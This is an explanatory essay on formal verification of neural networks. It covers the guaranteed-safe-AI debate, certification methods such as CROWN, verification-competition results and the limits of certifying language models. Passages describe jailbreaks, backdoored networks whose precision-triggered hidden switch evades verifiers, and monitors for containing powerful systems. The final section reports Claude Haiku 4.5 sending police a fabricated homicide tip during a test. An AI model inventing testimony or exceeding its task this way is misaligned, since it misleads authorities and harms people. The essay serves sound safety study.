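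They suggest making specification easier by stating the requirement for the whole system. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise every pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define a safe distance between a car and whatever is in front of it. A certificate for the vision network might then support one step of a larger proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues devote one paragraph of their survey of related work to the verification of neural networks and other learned systems. They note that the specifications in this literature typically concern a network's interfaces, and they refer readers to two introductory works. They endorse the kind of guarantee that Daniel's group worked on, but their reference list does not include the CLEVER, Fast-Lin or CROWN papers, so they do not build on the group's methods.

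### The dispute over world models

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats are physical. He cites the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used the tool PropCheck to prove that bugs in the software's own design would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk in place.

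Dickson also argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that verifies whether a DNA sequence is safe to synthesise. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google scientists spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

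Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for contributing to their paper, made a related objection in a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated". In his view, the approach moves the difficulty into the world model.

A co-author of the 2024 paper answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The main answer is that a world model can be sound without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees may be perfectly reliable without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, comparing each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that no pair lets the virus in, would be enough to show that a virus cannot infect humans without simulating a body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

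Fast-Lin's two lines enclose a ReLU in the same way, and as a result it fails to certify some safe inputs. But a ReLU has an exact definition, so anyone can prove that the lines enclose it. Nobody has such a definition of how proteins behave in a living body, so the claim that a model encloses reality has to rest on experiments. The laws of physics alone would not prove this claim because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from physics.

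The co-author's second safeguard is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. This helps where errors show up early enough for the backup to recover, as in a power grid, but it would help less against a single irreversible action.

The reply also narrows the proposal to containing a powerful system while still getting useful work out of it, with no attempt to change the system's goals. It recommends guaranteed safe AI for fields with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but calls it unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain to define safety formally. The two sides are closer on these points than their titles suggest. Dickson's objections are strongest against the DNA proposal, which the co-author admits is too hard for current capabilities.

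### Which objections also apply to CROWN?

Much of Dickson's criticism does not apply to a certificate, because a certificate is not a claim about the physical world. A neural network is itself a system of symbols, and the verifier has access to every weight. The starting data is not a problem either, since the input x₀ is a known list of numbers.

The gap between model and world also affects the choice of the ball, because someone has to decide that the changes within ε are the ones that matter, and no proof can confirm that they are. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to address this by having a generative model learn real-world changes to images, then using a verifier to certify a classifier against them. The learned model can also be wrong. The work calls a mismatch between specification and reality "common (and often unavoidable)" in formal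 verification and recommends that people check the changes the model has learned. The classifiers it could verify were smaller than popular networks such as ResNet and DenseNet, so Dickson's point about complexity also applies here to network size.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. For a certificate, a cryptographic fingerprint can easily show that the deployed weights are the ones the verifier examined, but not that the chip computes correctly. The co-author agrees that this requires trustworthy hardware.

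### What AI-written proofs change

Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would make proofs easy to produce. A prover could train only on the literature of mathematics and computer science, with little knowledge of the outside world. Nobody would have to trust it, because a program of a few hundred lines can check even a proof that was hard to find. At the time of the reply, success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 percent within a year.

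Progress since then has been much faster. By October 2026, AI systems, including OpenAI's, were producing proofs of major theorems in a form that a computer can check step by step. The cost of expert labour is therefore a much weaker objection to formal verification than it was in 2024, at least for software and hardware designed to be verified.

Better provers may help less with large neural networks. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any proof system. The networks people train may be easier to verify than the worst case, especially if developers follow Christiano's suggestion and train them to be verifiable.

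AI provers also don't solve the problem of deciding what to prove. A mathematical conjecture is stated precisely, but nobody has stated precisely what it means for an AI system to be harmless. Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs and argued that modelling and specification are the harder work. The co-author expects AI to help there too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding surprising cases that a draft specification gets wrong. Human experts would still have to write and audit the result, because an AI system that wrote its own specification could introduce errors or serve its own ends.

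## What can such a guarantee promise for an advanced AI system?

A valid certificate guarantees that, for one network and one input, no attack below a given size can succeed. The proof does not depend on how an attacker searches, so it holds even against a superhuman AI system with unlimited computing power. The certificate no longer applies once developers retrain the network, because it was proved for the old weights.

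### Attackers who ignore the limit

Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Justin Gilmer and colleagues, including CLEVER's critic Goodfellow, raised this objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The ℓp threat model also overstates attackers' power in one respect, because under it they can change every pixel, and few attackers have that much control over a camera's output.

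In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues describe both complaints but still defend the threat model. They call ℓp robustness a minimum requirement because a network that changes its answer in response to noise no human can see is unfit for security-critical work, whatever else an attacker might do. One of them, Zifan Wang, worked at the Center for AI Safety.

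The methods also extend to other changes, such as rotation. Rotating a picture alters nearly every pixel, but a single number, the angle, describes the rotation, and a verifier can bound the network's answer over a range of angles. The ranges can be very small, though. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which a robot's camera turns or moves slightly, for example shifting by a hundredth of a millimetre. The best verifiers proved 93 of 100 such properties and found counterexamples to six.

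A wider threat model would cover every change that leaves a picture's meaning intact. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can define such changes formally. A second neural network could judge whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

They conclude that certification ends the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defence. That is true for inputs inside the certified ball, but an attacker can still use inputs outside it. They also acknowledge that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few use certified defences.

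### From one input to the whole model

A certificate covers only inputs close to one particular input, and nobody can compute one for every picture a camera will ever take. To measure the robustness of the model as a whole, Mangal and colleagues use certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at radius ε. They prove that accuracy under any attack of size ε or less is, on average, at least as high as certified accuracy. The proof assumes that inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart and that no change within ε alters an input's true class.

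One network that Ladner and colleagues list classifies 83.5 percent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. The test images are only a sample, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, puts the true certified accuracy above 64.8 percent with 95 percent confidence. A network of the same design, trained for a limit of 8/255, has an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent at that limit.

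This is an average over inputs like those in the test set. An attacker who can choose the starting picture will choose one without a certificate. The theorem also does not apply if the system receives a different kind of data after deployment, which is the situation that most concerns alignment researchers.

A system can instead run the verifier on each input as it arrives and refuse to answer when certification fails. If certification succeeds, all inputs within ε of that input get the same answer, so if someone has altered a picture by no more than ε, the original would get that answer too. This guarantee needs no assumption about the data. But the verifier has to be fast, and Mangal and colleagues consider linear relaxations such as CROWN's too slow. They prefer networks trained to have a small, known Lipschitz constant. An attacker can also disable the system by feeding it inputs that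 fail certification.

A certified answer can still be wrong. A network that answers "cat" to everything is certified on every picture against changes of any size. Certified accuracy counts a certified answer only if it is also correct, so measuring it requires test inputs with known labels. Those labels would be missing for an advanced system working on questions that people cannot grade reliably.

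### The relaxation barrier and how to pass it

Fast-Lin and CROWN enclose each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. The tightest convex enclosure, meaning one without dents, is a triangle formed by the upper line and the two arms of the ReLU. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues, including CROWN's first author, Zhang, tested how much the triangle helps.

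Computing the best bound that triangles allow requires solving a separate optimisation problem for every neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The resulting certificates were only slightly larger than those from Wong and Kolter's fast method, and the smallest changes found by attacks were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as these certificates. Better lines cannot close most of this gap, because the same limit applies to every method that relaxes each layer separately in this way.

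The two-input network used to explain Fast-Lin shows the problem on a small scale. Its margin is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the true radius at the point (1, 1) is 1, but Fast-Lin and CROWN certify a radius of only 2/3. The triangle relaxation also gives 2/3, because the bound depends on the second neuron's upper line, which is one side of the triangle.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the gap:

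- If the second neuron is on, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 2 − 2ε.
- If it is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 2 − 2ε.

Both bounds are positive for every ε below 1, so the certificate rises to the true value.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team that Zhang advises, applies this idea to large networks. It first computes CROWN-style bounds and adjusts the slopes of the lines to improve them (the α part). If the bounds don't settle the question, it splits an uncertain neuron into two cases, on and off, and computes new bounds for each, using the extra information that the case provides (the β part). It drops every case it can prove safe and splits the rest again. Graphics cards handle many cases at once, but at worst the number of cases still doubles with each uncertain neuron. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) call this trade-off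 between scale and tightness the main obstacle to verification.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, in which each tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The table gives some of α,β-CROWN's results from Ladner and colleagues.

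| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The collision avoidance networks have 300 hidden neurons each. In 2017, some of their properties took days to check and others remained undecided. The competition allowed less than two minutes per property. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 test, had removed every image that plain CROWN could certify, so the 2018 method could not have produced any of the 127 proofs.

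VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. However, some of its 18 properties concern a change to a single pixel and others a change to all 150,528 input values, so the perfect score does not mean that the whole classifier is robust.

Current language models are hard to verify because of their size and because they are transformers, which contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 deliberately hard properties undecided at a limit of 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but that result is difficult to trust. A false proof would probably go unnoticed, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this test, had removed the images on which attacks succeeded. On other tests, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong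 or lacked a valid counterexample.

Llama-2-7b, the language model in the self-detoxification experiments, has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG-16.

### Proofs about exact numbers, computers that round

Verifiers usually prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, the standard 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. The order of operations can therefore change the result, and graphics cards, which add many numbers in parallel, can use a different order from one run to the next.

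Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier's guarantee can hold for the ideal network, computed in exact arithmetic, but fail for the deployed one. Many verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, but this only protects the proof about the ideal network. Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden switch that reacts to the precision or order of the arithmetic. The switch stays off in exact arithmetic, and all the verifiers they tested missed it. On the targeted hardware, it turns on and can change the network's behaviour arbitrarily.

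Such an attack requires someone to tamper with the network and know where it will run, but rounding can also cause errors without an attacker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an S-shaped activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Developers could guard against ordinary rounding by proving that the margin stays above a small positive number instead of zero. This would not stop a hidden switch, since its effect can be any size. Szász and colleagues mention a possible alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

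Verifiers can also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Language models

Words can't be changed by a small numerical amount, such as 0.01, the way pixels can. Counting changed letters is a poor measure of how much a text has changed, because "you may now delete the files" and "you may not delete the files" differ by one letter and have opposite meanings, while a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. Checking every text is impossible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens, which gives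 about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

Researchers often measure distance between embeddings instead, since these are lists of numbers. One test in the 2026 competition used small classifiers that sort sentences by their embeddings, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The test's designers generated variants of each sentence and took the smallest box containing their embeddings. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample in the box may correspond to no real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The classifiers have about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs do not cover the much larger language model that computes the embeddings.

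*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers representing the text change by up to 0.002. The method certified 54 percent of 50 samples when it multiplied its error estimates by a safety factor of 1.5, and 40 percent with a factor of 2. Random sampling and attacks found no false certificates with the larger factor, which is evidence of soundness but not proof. The same doubt applies to CLEVER. Even a strict proof would cover only one token, while a harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long.

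Other work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and goes by the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once enough characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack usually stops working. Both assumptions are plausible for a gibberish string that works only when every character is in place, but much less so for a persuasive request in ordinary English, which still works with a few typing errors.

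Guarantees for larger models are still more conditional. *BlockCert* (2025) presents a theorem, checked in the proof language Lean, that bounds how far a simplified copy of a transformer can differ from the original. The theorem requires a Lipschitz constant for every block of the network. For real transformers, including the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, *BlockCert* has to assume that part of this requirement is met, and it explicitly does not claim a guarantee that holds for every input.

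### A failure without an attack

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was taking part in an automated test that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages contained a police tip form.

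In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The model's instructions, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description of the perpetrator. The tip was marked as spam, and the police did not pass it on for investigation.

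Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone had tampered with the page. Certifying the model's output on that page would have shown only that Haiku 4.5 would send the same false tip if the page were slightly different. The output was harmful because the model had witnessed nothing and the form led to real police officers, and a guarantee about changes to the input covers neither fact. A ban on submitting forms during tests would have prevented the incident, and a simple program outside the model could have enforced it without any proof about the network.
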